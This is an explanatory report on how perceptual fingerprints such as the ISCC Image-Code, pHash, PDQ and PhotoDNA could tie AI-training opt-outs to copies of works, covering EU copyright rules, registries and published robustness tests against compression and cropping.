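# How reliably content fingerprints can carry consent and provenance claims for AI training data

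## Linking consent and origin to content instead of to files or websites

A content fingerprint is a short code that software computes from an image, a recording or a text so that it can recognise a copy later, even after the file name, web address and metadata are gone. One of the best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid to find known images of child sexual abuse. Regulators, standards bodies and companies now propose using fingerprints to look up whether the owner of a work has refused AI training, or where a piece of content came from.

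Suppose a photographer publishes a picture of a harbour on her own website and does not want anyone to train an AI model on it. She says so in a file on her site that tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) to keep out, and in a note inside the image file. A travel blog later reposts the picture, and the blog's software shrinks it, saves it again and removes the note. A crawler that reaches the blog finds no refusal, and the photographer can't add one because she has no access to the blog's server. She still refuses, and the two pictures look the same, but nothing connects her refusal to the copy.

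### The legal rule

Her refusal has legal force in the European Union. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to let people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information. This permission applies only where rightsholders have not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", for instance by machine-readable means when the content is online. Such a statement is called a rights reservation, or opt-out. An opt-out has no effect on mining for scientific research, which a separate article covers.

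The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, builds on this by requiring providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations. A voluntary code of practice, whose copyright chapter is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out steps for doing so. Companies that sign it commit to using crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file on the photographer's site, and to following other machine-readable protocols once standards bodies have adopted them or the interested parties have generally agreed on them. Agreement has been slow. According to *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on the technology industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, stakeholders disagreed at the Commission's first workshop in June 2026, and the Commission then delayed the second.

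The courts also have not settled how far the mining rule covers AI training. The EU Court of Justice's first generative AI case, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google, is pending. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Court's adviser on the case treats the questions about training as hypothetical and offers only provisional views on some of them.

The condition in Article 4 concerns the use of *works* and does not mention web addresses or particular files, but the most widely used tools attach a refusal to a web address. Keller (2024) similarly observes in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, a brief for the think tank Open Future, that an opt-out set for an individual media file comes closer to what the directive protects than one set for a domain.

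### Three ways to attach a refusal

Most owners who refuse consent do so by location. A website's owner puts a plain text file called robots.txt at the site's root, listing which crawlers may visit which parts. The convention dates from 1994 and takes very little effort, since one rule can cover a hundred thousand pictures and nobody has to build a database. Keller considers it more practical than any scheme that identifies works one by one, both for text on web pages and for news sites whose pages change within hours. The Disruptive Competition Project goes further, arguing that no other method is mature enough to express opt-outs.

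But the instruction doesn't move with the photograph. The travel blog has its own robots.txt, which the photographer cannot edit. *TDM·AI*, a position paper by Posth and Richly for a workshop on controlling AI crawlers, describes how this happens. Someone shares the picture on social media, an agency licenses it to a customer whose site has different settings, or a stranger republishes it without asking. The photographer may well have posted or licensed the picture herself. Keller adds that data can still end up in a dataset if a site without such rules merely links to it or embeds it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no owner can opt out every instance of a work across the web.

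Hutiri and colleagues also cite studies in which crawlers ignored robots.txt or posed as other crawlers with fewer restrictions. Attaching refusals in a better way would not fix this separate problem, because a developer who ignores a refusal on a website has no more reason to look one up in a database.

The photographer can instead put her refusal in the file's metadata, the fields where cameras and editing programs store the date, the author's name and a copyright notice. C2PA, an industry standard for signed provenance records, allows this metadata to include a statement about AI training. She can add the statement before she sends the picture to anyone, and she doesn't need the cooperation of the websites that later host it. The statement covers only that picture, so she can refuse training on her harbour picture and allow it on all her others.

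A notice stored in a photo's metadata is often lost when a blog reposts the photo. Web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files, as the Disruptive Competition Project points out, and anyone can rewrite the fields that remain. Posth and Richly note that format conversion and screenshots also separate the notice from the image. A photographer cannot easily add a notice to copies that have been circulating for years, and if she sells her rights, the old copies still carry the old notice.

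The Disruptive Competition Project argues the technology industry's case for keeping to robots.txt, while Sebastian Posth founded and runs Liccium, which is testing a fingerprint-based opt-out directory. Although they want opposite outcomes, both say that embedded metadata does not last in ordinary circulation. Their agreement is probably the best evidence for this short of a measurement.

A fingerprint registry stores the photographer's refusal separately from both the website and the file. The photographer computes a code, or fingerprint, from the picture and records it in the registry, a database of fingerprints and the claims people have made about the content. Anyone who later finds a copy can compute the code from that copy and look it up. Posth and Richly call this soft binding, in contrast to the hard binding of metadata stored in the file. If the blog strips the metadata from its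 copy, the claim remains in the registry.

Central storage also lets the photographer refuse after publication, for copies she has lost track of, and change her mind later by editing one record. This advantage is central to the argument in Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a post on a legal blog. The post also makes a stronger claim, that copying and reformatting cannot alter the fingerprint. That is true of the code stored in the registry, but the blog's copy of the photograph carries no code. The developer has to compute a new one from the pixels left by the blog's software, and it may differ from the stored code. Location and metadata fail whenever the photograph is copied, whereas a fingerprint fails some of the time, and someone has to measure how often.

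A registry also needs an institution to run it, and Keller expects this to take significant resources for checking claims, resolving conflicts and security. CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot, is already a working example, though it records works in the public domain or under open licences rather than opt-outs. Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, count over 6.6 million verified declarations in it. They also write that creators still have no reliable way to make an opt-out reach the AI companies that must respect it.

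### Exact codes and perceptual codes

The usual way to compute a code from a file is a cryptographic hash, such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string of bits. Changing a single bit of the input alters about half the bits of the output, in a pattern that nobody can predict. Identical files always give the same code, and different files in practice never do. C2PA therefore uses cryptographic hashes to show that nobody has changed a file since someone signed its record. They would be useless to the photographer, though, because the blog has saved the harbour picture again at a smaller size, and the copy's hash is no more similar to the original's than the hash of an unrelated file would be.

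A perceptual hash is a code built from coarse features, such as the pattern of light and dark across a picture. It leaves out fine detail so that content that looks or sounds alike gets similar codes. Shrinking the harbour picture barely changes that pattern, so the new code differs from the old one in a few positions at most. Hamming distance measures how alike two codes of equal length are by counting the positions at which they differ. Registry proposals in Europe mostly rely on the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard that combines perceptual and exact codes in one identifier for text, images, audio and video.

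Two cryptographic hashes match only if they are equal. With perceptual hashes, someone has to decide how close two codes must be to count as a match, and much of what follows depends on that decision.

### The lookup chain

To respect the photographer's refusal, the crawler's developer has to compute the code, search the registry, apply a threshold and act on the claim.

A crawler can read robots.txt before it fetches anything, but a developer has to download a picture to compute its fingerprint and check it. The developer must also use the same algorithm as the registry, because the distance between codes from different algorithms is meaningless.

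Searching a large database for an identical code is quick, but finding every code within a certain distance is harder, and training sets can contain billions of items. Keller warned in 2024 that ISCC was untested at that scale. CommonsDB has since shown that a registry can hold millions of records, but storing them is easier than checking billions of incoming files against them.

The search returns the nearest codes and their distances. The developer compares each distance with the match threshold, the largest distance at which two fingerprints count as the same content. Two codes match when *d*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*r*)) ≤ *t*, where *h*(*x*) is the code of the blog's copy, *h*(*r*) is the registered code, *d* is the Hamming distance and *t* is the threshold.

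If there is a match, the developer reads the claim and acts on it, in this case by leaving the picture out of the training set. How trustworthy the claim is depends on who made it. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* notes that anyone who has the file can compute its ISCC, which here includes the owner of the travel blog as well as the photographer. CommonsDB therefore requires each declaration to have a timestamp and a signature tied to a web domain. These show who made the declaration and when, but not whether that person owns the work, so even a perfect match can lead to a false claim. The registry that a recent European Commission study considers would not "adjudicate ownership" either, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*.

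### Missed matches and false matches

The threshold can cause the system to fail to recognise a real copy (a false negative) or to treat unrelated content as a copy (a false positive).

An invented example shows how missed matches and false matches depend on each other. Suppose the codes are 64 bits long. The travel blog's shrunken copy differs from the registered photograph in 4 bits. A heavily cropped copy on another site, with a caption across it, differs in 14. Another photographer's picture of a different harbour under a similar sky differs in 12. With a threshold of 8, the system recognises the shrunken copy but misses the cropped one. With a threshold of 14, it recognises both copies but also attaches the first photographer's refusal to the other photographer's picture. No threshold gets all three right, because the unrelated picture's code is closer to the original's than the cropped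 copy's is.

Raising the threshold *t* can only reduce missed matches and add false ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Adjusting the threshold therefore trades one kind of error for the other, while a better algorithm can reduce both by giving copies smaller distances and unrelated pictures larger ones. One error rate means little without the other rate at the same threshold.

Whether a missed match or a false match does more harm depends on the claim being recorded. In an opt-out registry, a missed match lets a developer train on a picture whose owner refused, while a false match removes a picture whose owner may not have objected. In a registry of free works such as CommonsDB, a false match is the error that hurts an owner, because it marks a protected picture as free to use.

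### When the link holds

Whether a fingerprint can do this job depends on three things, and the first is how the copy was altered. Shrinking and recompressing are mild changes. Cropping, captions, filters and collages remove or add content, and at some point a person would hesitate to call the result the same picture.

Scale matters just as much, because each file a developer checks could accidentally match any record in the registry. If the probability of a false match in a single comparison were one in a billion, checking a file against 6.6 million records would produce a false match about once in every 150 lookups. A developer who checked a billion pictures would get about 6.6 million false matches.

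The travel blog's software was not designed to hide the harbour picture, but other people may try to defeat a fingerprint deliberately. In an evasion attack, someone makes a small change to a picture so that its fingerprint no longer matches. In a collision attack, someone alters one picture until it matches the fingerprint of another. Error rates measured on careless copying give no assurance against either attack. How reliably a fingerprint links the photograph to its owner's refusal therefore always depends on the changes made to the photograph, the scale at which the fingerprint is used, and who, if anyone, is trying to defeat it.

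## How a perceptual fingerprint is computed and compared

The blog's smaller copy of the harbour picture gets almost the same perceptual hash as the original because the software discards most of a picture before it computes the code. The Image-Code, the ISCC's code for images, works this way, and *ISCC-UNIT Content-Code Image* describes the method step by step. Titusz Pan, who maintains the ISCC project's reference software, drafted it for the ISO group that wrote the standard.

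### From a photograph to 1,024 grey pixels

The software first turns the picture upright if the file has an orientation tag, puts white behind any transparent areas and trims borders of a single colour. It then converts the picture to grey and shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels. If the harbour photograph was 3,200 pixels wide and 2,400 high, each remaining pixel covers about 100 × 75 original ones. Details such as ropes and faces disappear, but the sky, the water and the quay remain as lighter and darker areas. A copy that the blog has shrunk to 800 pixels wide produces nearly the same 1,024 grey values, and so does a stretched copy, because the software makes every picture square.

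Pan's draft requires conforming programs to compute the same code from the same 32 × 32 grey values, but it lets them prepare the picture with different tools. A registry and an AI developer could therefore both follow the draft and still get slightly different codes from the same file. Pan advises developers who want their codes to agree to choose the same tool.

### From grey pixels to 64 bits

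Next comes the discrete cosine transform, a calculation that JPEG compression also uses. It breaks the picture down into a sum of fixed patterns of light and dark waves, some broad and some fine. For each pattern it gives a number, the coefficient, which measures how strongly that pattern is present:

*F*(*u*, *v*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) · cos(π(2*x* + 1)*u* / 64) · cos(π(2*y* + 1)*v* / 64)

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the grey value in column *x* and row *y*, both counted from 0 to 31, and the sum runs over all 1,024 pixels. The indices *u* and *v* are the numbers of times the pattern switches between light and dark across the picture and down it, respectively. *F*(0, 0) is the sum of all the grey values. For *F*(1, 0), the weights are positive in the left half and negative in the right half, so the coefficient is high when the left side is lighter. *F*(0, 1) is the equivalent for top and bottom, so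 it is high for a bright sky over dark water.

The Image-Code keeps only the 64 coefficients that describe the broadest patterns, those with *u* and *v* both between 0 and 7. The software then sets each coefficient above the median of the 64 to 1 and the rest to 0.

An invented example with nine coefficients instead of 64 shows what happens when the blog saves the picture again. Recompression mostly rounds off fine detail, so the coefficients for broad patterns change only a little.

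| Coefficient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 620 | −85 | 40 | 112 | 17 | −22 | −57 | 9 | 14 |
| Original bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value after recompression | 618 | −83 | 41 | 110 | 13 | −24 | −55 | 10 | 16 |
| Bit after recompression | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The median of the original values is 14, which gives the code 101110000. After recompression the median is 13 and the code is 101100001. All nine values have changed, but only the fifth and ninth bits differ, so the Hamming distance is 2. Those two coefficients were close to the median and switched sides. The fourth coefficient also moved by 2, but at 110 it is far from the median, so its bit stays the same.

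Bits in an Image-Code normally flip in pairs. Half of the 64 coefficients lie above their median, so the code contains 32 ones and 32 zeros unless some values are exactly equal. When one bit changes from 1 to 0, another must change from 0 to 1. Distances between 64-bit Image-Codes are therefore normally even, and a match threshold of 9 gives the same matches as a threshold of 8.

Comparing with the median also keeps some common edits from changing the fingerprint. Brightening every pixel by the same amount changes only *F*(0, 0), which is the largest coefficient in practically any photograph, so its bit stays 1. Raising the contrast multiplies the other coefficients by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Neither result holds once parts of the picture turn pure white or pure black.

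Programmers had used this method for years before the ISCC adopted it. A hash called pHash also shrinks the picture, applies the transform and compares the low coefficients with their median. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate International Standard Content Code (ISCC)*, a discussion on the task tracker of Wikipedia's parent organisation, a developer switched off the ISCC's preparation steps and changed the scaling method from bicubic to Lanczos. The resulting codes were identical to those from pHash in ImageHash, a common Python library. Published tests of pHash are therefore a good guide to the Image-Code, though not an exact one, because scaling and trimming can flip bits whose coefficients are close to the median. The same discussion includes an estimate that bicubic scaling lowers accuracy by about 5%, but no test to support it.

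### Why cropping moves many coefficients at once

Every coefficient depends on every pixel. The ISCC project's Rust code applies the transform to whole rows and then whole columns, weighting each pixel by its position in the frame. After a crop, the software resizes what is left to 32 × 32 pixels, so almost everything in the picture moves.

Suppose a row of 32 pixels has 16 light pixels of water on the left and 16 dark pixels of quay on the right. If someone crops away the left fifth of the picture and the rest is stretched back to 32 pixels, the row has 12 light pixels and 20 dark ones. The table gives the row's first seven coefficients after the overall sum, scaled so that the first is 100 before the crop.

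| Switches between light and dark (*u*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crop | 100 | 0 | −33 | 0 | 20 | 0 | −15 |
| After the crop | 92 | 35 | −13 | −25 | −8 | 12 | 13 |

Moving one edge by four pixels has changed all seven coefficients and reversed the signs of the fifth and seventh. The coefficients of the finer patterns change most. The seventh pattern switches between light and dark about every 4.6 pixels, so a four-pixel shift nearly reverses it. The first pattern switches only once in the whole row, so its coefficient barely changes. Recompression can flip only the bits whose coefficients are already close to the median, but a crop can change coefficients by more than their own size and so flip bits almost anywhere in the code.

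Trimming plain borders removes an added white frame, but it can't restore an edge that has been cropped off. A caption across the picture also disturbs the fingerprint, because the changed pixels contribute to all 64 coefficients, but the effect is milder because the rest of the picture stays in place.

### PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

PDQ, which Facebook open-sourced in 2019, is a larger version of the same idea. It starts from 64 × 64 grey pixels, keeps 16 × 16 coefficients and compares each with their median, which gives 256 bits. The extra coefficients describe the picture in more detail, which helps PDQ tell one harbour from another.

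The ISCC standard also permits Image-Codes of up to 256 bits, the length of a PDQ hash, but a code of that length does not necessarily capture as much detail. Pan describes the extra bits as coming from three more squares of coefficients, at the top right, bottom left and bottom right. In an early version of the project's Rust code, however, these squares start only one row or one column away from the first, so the four overlap and together cover only 81 different coefficients, while PDQ uses 256.

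Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs its likely steps from the developers' papers and a Microsoft presentation. The software shrinks the picture to 26 × 26 grey pixels and divides it into 36 squares of 6 × 6 pixels, with neighbouring squares overlapping by two pixels. In each square, it adds up the increases and decreases in brightness separately for the horizontal and vertical directions. This gives four numbers per square and 144 in all, each between 0 and 255.

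These values are numbers, not bits, so Hamming distance does not suit them. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If every one of the 144 values changes by 10, the distance is 120. Steinebach knows of no official threshold, and deriving one from theory would be difficult. In 160,000 test photographs the values averaged about 64, half the average that an even spread between 0 and 255 would give, and they were higher in the middle than at the edges.

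Each PhotoDNA value describes one small part of the picture, so a logo in a corner changes only the values of the squares near it, whereas in the ISCC and PDQ codes it affects every coefficient. But PhotoDNA's squares have fixed places in the frame, so cropping moves content from one square into another, and Steinebach found cropping to be PhotoDNA's weak point.

A learned hash replaces the hand-written steps with a neural network. The best-known example is NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021 for recognising known abuse images and later abandoned. Apple trained a network to turn a picture into a list of 128 numbers, so that a picture and an edited copy give nearly the same list and unrelated pictures give different ones. A second step converts the list into 96 bits, each recording which side of a fixed plane the list falls on. An edit flips a bit only if it moves the list across that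 bit's plane.

A learned hash can in principle cope with crops, because its developers can train it on cropped copies. But nobody can tell from the network which edits will flip which bits, as they can from the formula for the cosine transform. Developers have to test for this, and the results depend on the training data. Newer designs such as DINOHash are also trained against deliberate attacks.

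| Hash | Starting picture | Code | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISCC Image-Code | 32 × 32 grey pixels | 64 bits, extendable to 256 | Hamming distance |
| PDQ | 64 × 64 grey pixels | 256 bits | Hamming distance |
| PhotoDNA, as reconstructed | 26 × 26 grey pixels | 144 values from 0 to 255 | Euclidean distance |
| NeuralHash | Colour picture | 96 bits | Equality, in Apple's design |

A distance of 10 is about a sixth of the length of an Image-Code but 4% of the length of a PDQ code, and in PhotoDNA it is a tiny difference. A registry therefore can't infer the right threshold for one hash from a threshold that works for another.

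### Sound and text

The ISCC's audio code starts with Chromaprint, an open-source program for identifying music. Chromaprint converts each short stretch of sound into a 32-bit number that depends mainly on which notes are strong at that moment. The ISCC then combines the resulting list of numbers using SimHash, which takes the majority value at each bit position. For example, SimHash combines the short codes 1011, 1001 and 0011 into 1011. A little noise alters some of the numbers but rarely changes the majority at a given position.

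The Rust code takes such a vote over the whole recording, then over each quarter of it, and finally over three groups of the numbers sorted by size. The full result has 256 bits, but a standard audio unit keeps only the first 64, with 32 from the whole recording and 32 from its first quarter. Cutting the opening of a song will therefore change the fingerprint more than cutting the same amount near the end, and a ten-second clip from the middle has little chance of matching.

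For text, the software cleans up the characters and cuts the text into overlapping pieces of 13 characters, each starting one character after the last. It converts every piece into a number and summarises the set with MinHash, which scrambles the numbers with a fixed function, keeps the smallest result, and repeats this with other fixed functions. For each function, the chance that two texts have the same smallest result is *J*, the number of different pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in both together. The 64-bit code takes one bit from each of 64 such results. When two texts' results differ, their bits still match half the time, so the codes differ in 32 × (1 − *J*) bits on average.

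If a blog corrects one letter in a 1,000-character article, the correction replaces 13 of the article's 988 pieces. *J* is then 975/1,001, or about 0.97, and the expected distance is less than one bit. If a page quotes 1,000 characters from a 10,000-character article, *J* is about 0.1 and the expected distance is almost 29 bits, compared with 32 for two texts with nothing in common. The code therefore can't reliably distinguish such an excerpt from an unrelated text. A translation or thorough paraphrase shares practically no 13-character pieces with the original, so the code can't distinguish it from an unrelated text either.

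### The units of an ISCC

A full ISCC consists of several codes, which the standard calls units. ISO (2024) requires a Data-Code and an Instance-Code, and the usual form adds a Meta-Code and a Content-Code, which is the Image-Code or its equivalent for sound, text or video. When software joins the units, it keeps only the first 64 bits of each. The usual ISCC is therefore 256 bits long, like a PDQ code, but only 64 of those bits describe what the picture looks like.

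The Meta-Code comes from the title and any description or other metadata. A match shows that two files have similar metadata, which is weak evidence on its own, since many photographers have a picture called "Harbour at dawn". A developer who finds the blog's copy without its title can't recompute the Meta-Code.

The Data-Code measures the similarity of the raw bytes, regardless of what they represent. Pan's *ISCC-UNIT Data-Code* describes how the software cuts the file into chunks of about 1,024 bytes and summarises them with MinHash, as it does with pieces of text. If someone only removes the copyright note from the harbour file, most chunks stay the same and the Data-Codes remain close. If the blog's software recompresses the picture, nearly all the bytes change, and the Data-Codes look unrelated although the two pictures look the same.

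The Instance-Code is a cryptographic hash of the file, so two codes match only if the files are identical. In *ISCC-UNIT Instance-Code*, Pan regards the short versions only as checksums for detecting accidental changes. An application that needs protection against deliberate forgery can store a longer version, up to 256 bits.

To compare two ISCCs, software checks whether the Instance-Codes are equal and calculates the Hamming distance for each of the other units. Pan does not set a threshold, since it varies with the unit and the application. An example in the documentation for the ISCC project's Python software compares the code of a text file with a second code that has the same Meta-Code and Content-Code but random values for the other two units. The distances are 0 for metadata, 0 for content and 33 for data, and the Instance-Codes do not match. The distance of 33 is close to the average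 of 32 expected by chance for two random 64-bit codes.

The blog's copy of the harbour picture would give much the same result, with a small distance for content, a distance near 32 for data and no match on the Instance-Code. Only the 64-bit Image-Code would link this copy to the photographer's refusal.

### Similar files and the same work

An ISCC identifies a digital asset, which ISO defines as a file or stream in a particular format. Copyright protects works, and a work can exist in many files that have little in common. The ISWC, the standard code for musical works, identifies a composition, not its recordings or scores. If two bands record the same song, the song has one ISWC but the recordings have unrelated ISCCs. TIB's *The International Standard Content Code (ISCC)*, a post from a German national library, draws the same contrast between the ISCC and established identifiers.

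Two photographers who stand in the same place at the same time can take pictures with nearly identical fingerprints, even though each owns a separate work. A single file can also contain several works. If a photograph includes a mural, matching the photograph's fingerprint does not reveal whether the mural's painter has refused AI training.

Software that compares fingerprints detects similar files, so Wolters Kluwer goes too far in writing that layered fingerprints "can detect the same work" after compression, cropping and minor edits. In the photographer's case, detecting similar files is usually enough, since a near-identical file is nearly always a copy of her picture. But linking a file to a work is still an inference, and someone has to be responsible for it. A registry therefore has to record which work a code belongs to and who made that connection.

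Pan's draft of the ISCC standard forbids using an ISCC to replace established identifiers such as the ISBN or ISWC, and provides a metadata field in which a publisher can link an e-book's ISCC to its ISBN.

The ISO standard reserves a place for a further unit, the Semantic-Code, but does not yet define how to compute it. The ISCC project has published an early proof of concept for images, intended to recognise variations that the Image-Code misses. Such a unit might well match a heavily cropped copy to the original harbour picture. It would also give the other photographer's picture a code closer to the original's, since the code represents a picture's subject and both pictures have the same one.

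## Matching after re-encoding, resizing, cropping and other ordinary edits

Published tests consistently show that perceptual hashes nearly always recognise a copy of an image that has been shrunk and saved again. They also show that a modest crop can break the match, even when the picture was cropped only to fit a page.

### Seven edits to 250,000 photographs

McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, made seven altered versions of each of 250,000 Flickr photographs and compared each version's code with the original's. The table shows the average share of bits that changed. Unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits, so a value near 50% means the code no longer links the copy to its original.

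| Edit | pHash (64 bits) | PDQ (256 bits) | NeuralHash (96 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging to 150% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Saving at JPEG quality 30 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Windows thumbnail, 96 pixels | 2.5% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Logo in the bottom-right corner | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 16.9% | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Black border, 30 pixels wide | 26.6% | 39.5% | 7.6% |
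| Mirroring | 49.0% | 49.8% | 28.2% |

Recompressing at JPEG quality 30, a harsh setting, left 84% of the pHash codes unchanged. A few photographs did worse than the averages suggest, and the code of at least one ended up 30 bits away from that of the original.

The crop kept 81% of the picture's area, and a viewer who had never seen the original would hardly notice it. It still changed pHash codes by an average of 11 bits and PDQ codes by an average of 83. PDQ probably does worse because it also records finer patterns, which a shift disturbs most. NeuralHash, the only learned hash in the test, changed by about 6 bits.

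Adding the logo changed the pHash code by 8 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so some copies with a logo would pass a threshold that others fail. The border results do not apply to the ISCC, because its software trims plain borders before computing the code.

Mirroring does the most damage to pHash and PDQ. Flipping a picture left to right multiplies each cosine transform coefficient *F*(*u*, *v*) by (−1)^*u*, so the coefficients with odd *u* change sign. Each bit of the hash records whether a coefficient is above the median, which is usually close to zero, so a change of sign usually flips the bit. Half of pHash's 64 coefficients have an odd *u*, so about 32 bits flip, and the mirrored copy is about as far from the original in Hamming distance as an unrelated picture.

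The other 32 bits still agree almost perfectly, and *Beyond Hamming Distance* (McKeown, 2025) introduces a distance measure that uses them. It calculates separate distances for the even and odd columns of the code, does the same for the rows, and keeps the smaller distance from each pair. McKeown estimated how often a mirrored copy scores closer to its original than an unrelated picture does. With the new measure, the figure rose from about 50%, which is chance, to 99% for pHash, and it rose to almost 100% for PDQ. A registry could adopt this measure without recomputing any stored codes.

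The same approach did not work for crops. When McKeown cut a quarter of the picture from the top and from the left, the figure was 59% for pHash and 53% for PDQ, and none of the paper's three new measures improved either figure. NeuralHash reached 99.6% with ordinary Hamming distance. A crop probably changes so much of a pHash or PDQ code that little similarity remains for a better measure to detect.

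### PhotoDNA and a few rows of pixels

Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, each shrunk to 400 pixels on its longer side. The crops removed rows and columns of pixels from the top and left edges. The table shows the percentage of altered copies that match at four Euclidean distance thresholds.

| Threshold | JPEG quality 30 | 1 row and column removed | 4 removed | 9 removed | 19 removed |
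|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 16.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 85.5 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 100 | 100 | 99.95 | 98.9 | 5.4 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 38.4 |

Steinebach considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise. At 150, PhotoDNA recognises nearly all the compressed copies but only one in six of those cropped by nine rows and columns. At 250, it recognises most of these cropped copies but also matches some unrelated pictures in the same set. Even at 300, it misses most copies cropped by 19 rows and columns, although 19 pixels is less than 5% of the longer side.

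The effect of a crop depends on the share of the picture it removes, not the number of pixels. Steinebach repeated the nine-row crop on 40,000 photographs, most of them 640 pixels long, and 87% of the copies stayed within a distance of 150. Cropping nine rows from the harbour picture at its full 3,200 pixels would make little difference, but cropping 5% from each side would probably matter.

Steinebach also quotes a claim from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that PhotoDNA misses fewer than 2% of copies. The results for compression and resizing are consistent with that claim, but those for crops of more than a few rows are consistent with it only at loose thresholds.

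### Newer tests of the same algorithms

These two studies appeared in 2023 and 2024, and most of the algorithms have not changed since. pHash and PDQ are fixed formulas, and researchers still test the version of NeuralHash that shipped on iPhones. The exception is PhotoDNA, for which Steinebach cites a June 2023 Microsoft note about an update that deals with mirroring and rotation. That update gives no reason to expect better results on crops.

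*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. The researchers built a registry of 98,985 product photographs, applied 35 different edits to 2,000 of them and looked up every edited copy. One measure is how often the nearest code in the registry belonged to the right original, at any distance. A stricter measure also requires the distance to fall within a threshold that allows about one false match in ten million comparisons.

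Every method found nearly all the copies after ordinary compression, resizing, or changes in brightness and colour. After a centred crop that kept 70% of each side, PDQ almost never ranked the right original first, and it did no better on copies rotated by 15 degrees. Mirrored copies and quarter turns are easier to match, because software can compute PDQ codes for all eight flipped and rotated versions and look up each one. Doing so raised PDQ's detection rate over all 35 edits from 49.5% to 54.6% at the strict threshold.

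Smaller tests on medical images show the same pattern. In *ReuScope* (2026), an audit of reused endoscopy images, all 50 test frames still matched after JPEG compression or resizing, but none matched after cropping to 90% of the original width and height. In *Dataset Collections* (2026), which covers 883 CT scans, clipping the range of intensities left 96% of the scans recognisable, but spatial changes of a few voxels (three-dimensional pixels) left fewer than 9% recognisable.

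### Whether the ISCC survives cropping

According to Wolters Kluwer's post, layered fingerprints can still detect a work after cropping, among other changes. The ISCC's own design goals, as set out in Pan's draft, only require the Image-Code to withstand format conversion, scaling, compression and minor edits. They don't mention cropping, though a very small crop might count as a minor edit.

The Image-Code uses the same transform and median rule as pHash, so a small crop should change both codes by similar amounts. When McKeown and Buchanan cropped 5% from each side, the median distance for pHash was 10 bits. If the Image-Code behaves similarly, a registry with a threshold of 8 would miss at least half of such copies. This estimate is inferred from pHash, not measured on the ISCC.

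Kazempourradi and colleagues measured the ISCC directly, on the larger crop that keeps 70% of each side. The Image-Code ranked the right original first for only 12% of the copies. Even that figure may overstate how well the code handles cropping. Product photographs often have plain backgrounds, so in some of them the crop probably removed only margins that the ISCC's software would have trimmed anyway. The harbour picture has no plain margin. If the travel blog crops it from 3,200 × 2,400 pixels to a square, it loses a quarter of its width, and the Image-Code will probably not find the copy.

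Trimming does help with added margins. When Kazempourradi and colleagues padded the pictures by 25%, the ISCC found every copy, and no other hash handled the padding well. The ISCC did poorly on added noise, ranking the right original first for 52% of the copies, compared with 100% for PDQ.

Across all 35 edits, the 64-bit Image-Code detected 42.7% of copies at the strict threshold, and the 256-bit version detected 45.8%. These figures weight a light recompression the same as a crop that keeps 30% of each side, so they don't predict what share of copies a registry would miss.

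C2PA allows fingerprints to be combined with invisible watermarks, but embedding a watermark moved the ISCC codes of 62% of the images past the match threshold, so they no longer matched the originals. A strict threshold probably allows only a few bits of a 64-bit code to change. A photographer who watermarks her pictures should therefore register the fingerprint of the watermarked version, or of both versions.

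### Finding crops and collages

Recognising a crop requires a description that does not depend on where things lie in the frame. One long-established approach uses local features. SIFT, the best-known method, finds hundreds of distinctive points in a picture, such as corners, and describes the patch around each with 128 numbers. Points inside the crop are still there afterwards, so the software can pair them with points in the original and check whether one shift, rotation or change of scale explains all the pairs. This also works when the picture is only one part of a collage.

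The drawback of SIFT features is their size. *Image Hashing Robust Against Cropping and Rotation* (Steinebach, Berwanger and Liu, 2023) estimates that they would take up 250 GB for a million images, and that features from SURF, a faster alternative, would take up 129 GB. A million 64-bit Image-Codes take up 8 MB.

Steinebach and colleagues propose a compromise in which a neural network finds the objects in a picture, such as people and cars, and the software computes a 32-byte hash for each one. If a crop leaves one object whole, its hash can still match. This needs only about 580 MB per million images, but it takes around 130 milliseconds per picture and depends on the network finding the same objects again. One version recognised just 93% of copies after plain scaling. A hash of the whole picture handles scaling almost perfectly, so they suggest storing that too. The method might also find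 no object to hash in a photograph of empty sea and sky.

The other approach is learned copy detection, in which developers train a network on pictures and edited copies of them until it gives a picture and its copy similar lists of numbers. Much of this work goes back to the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, which Meta researchers helped to organise and which drew more than 200 participants. They had to find which of 50,000 query images were copies of images in a reference set of one million, and only 10,000 of the queries were copies.

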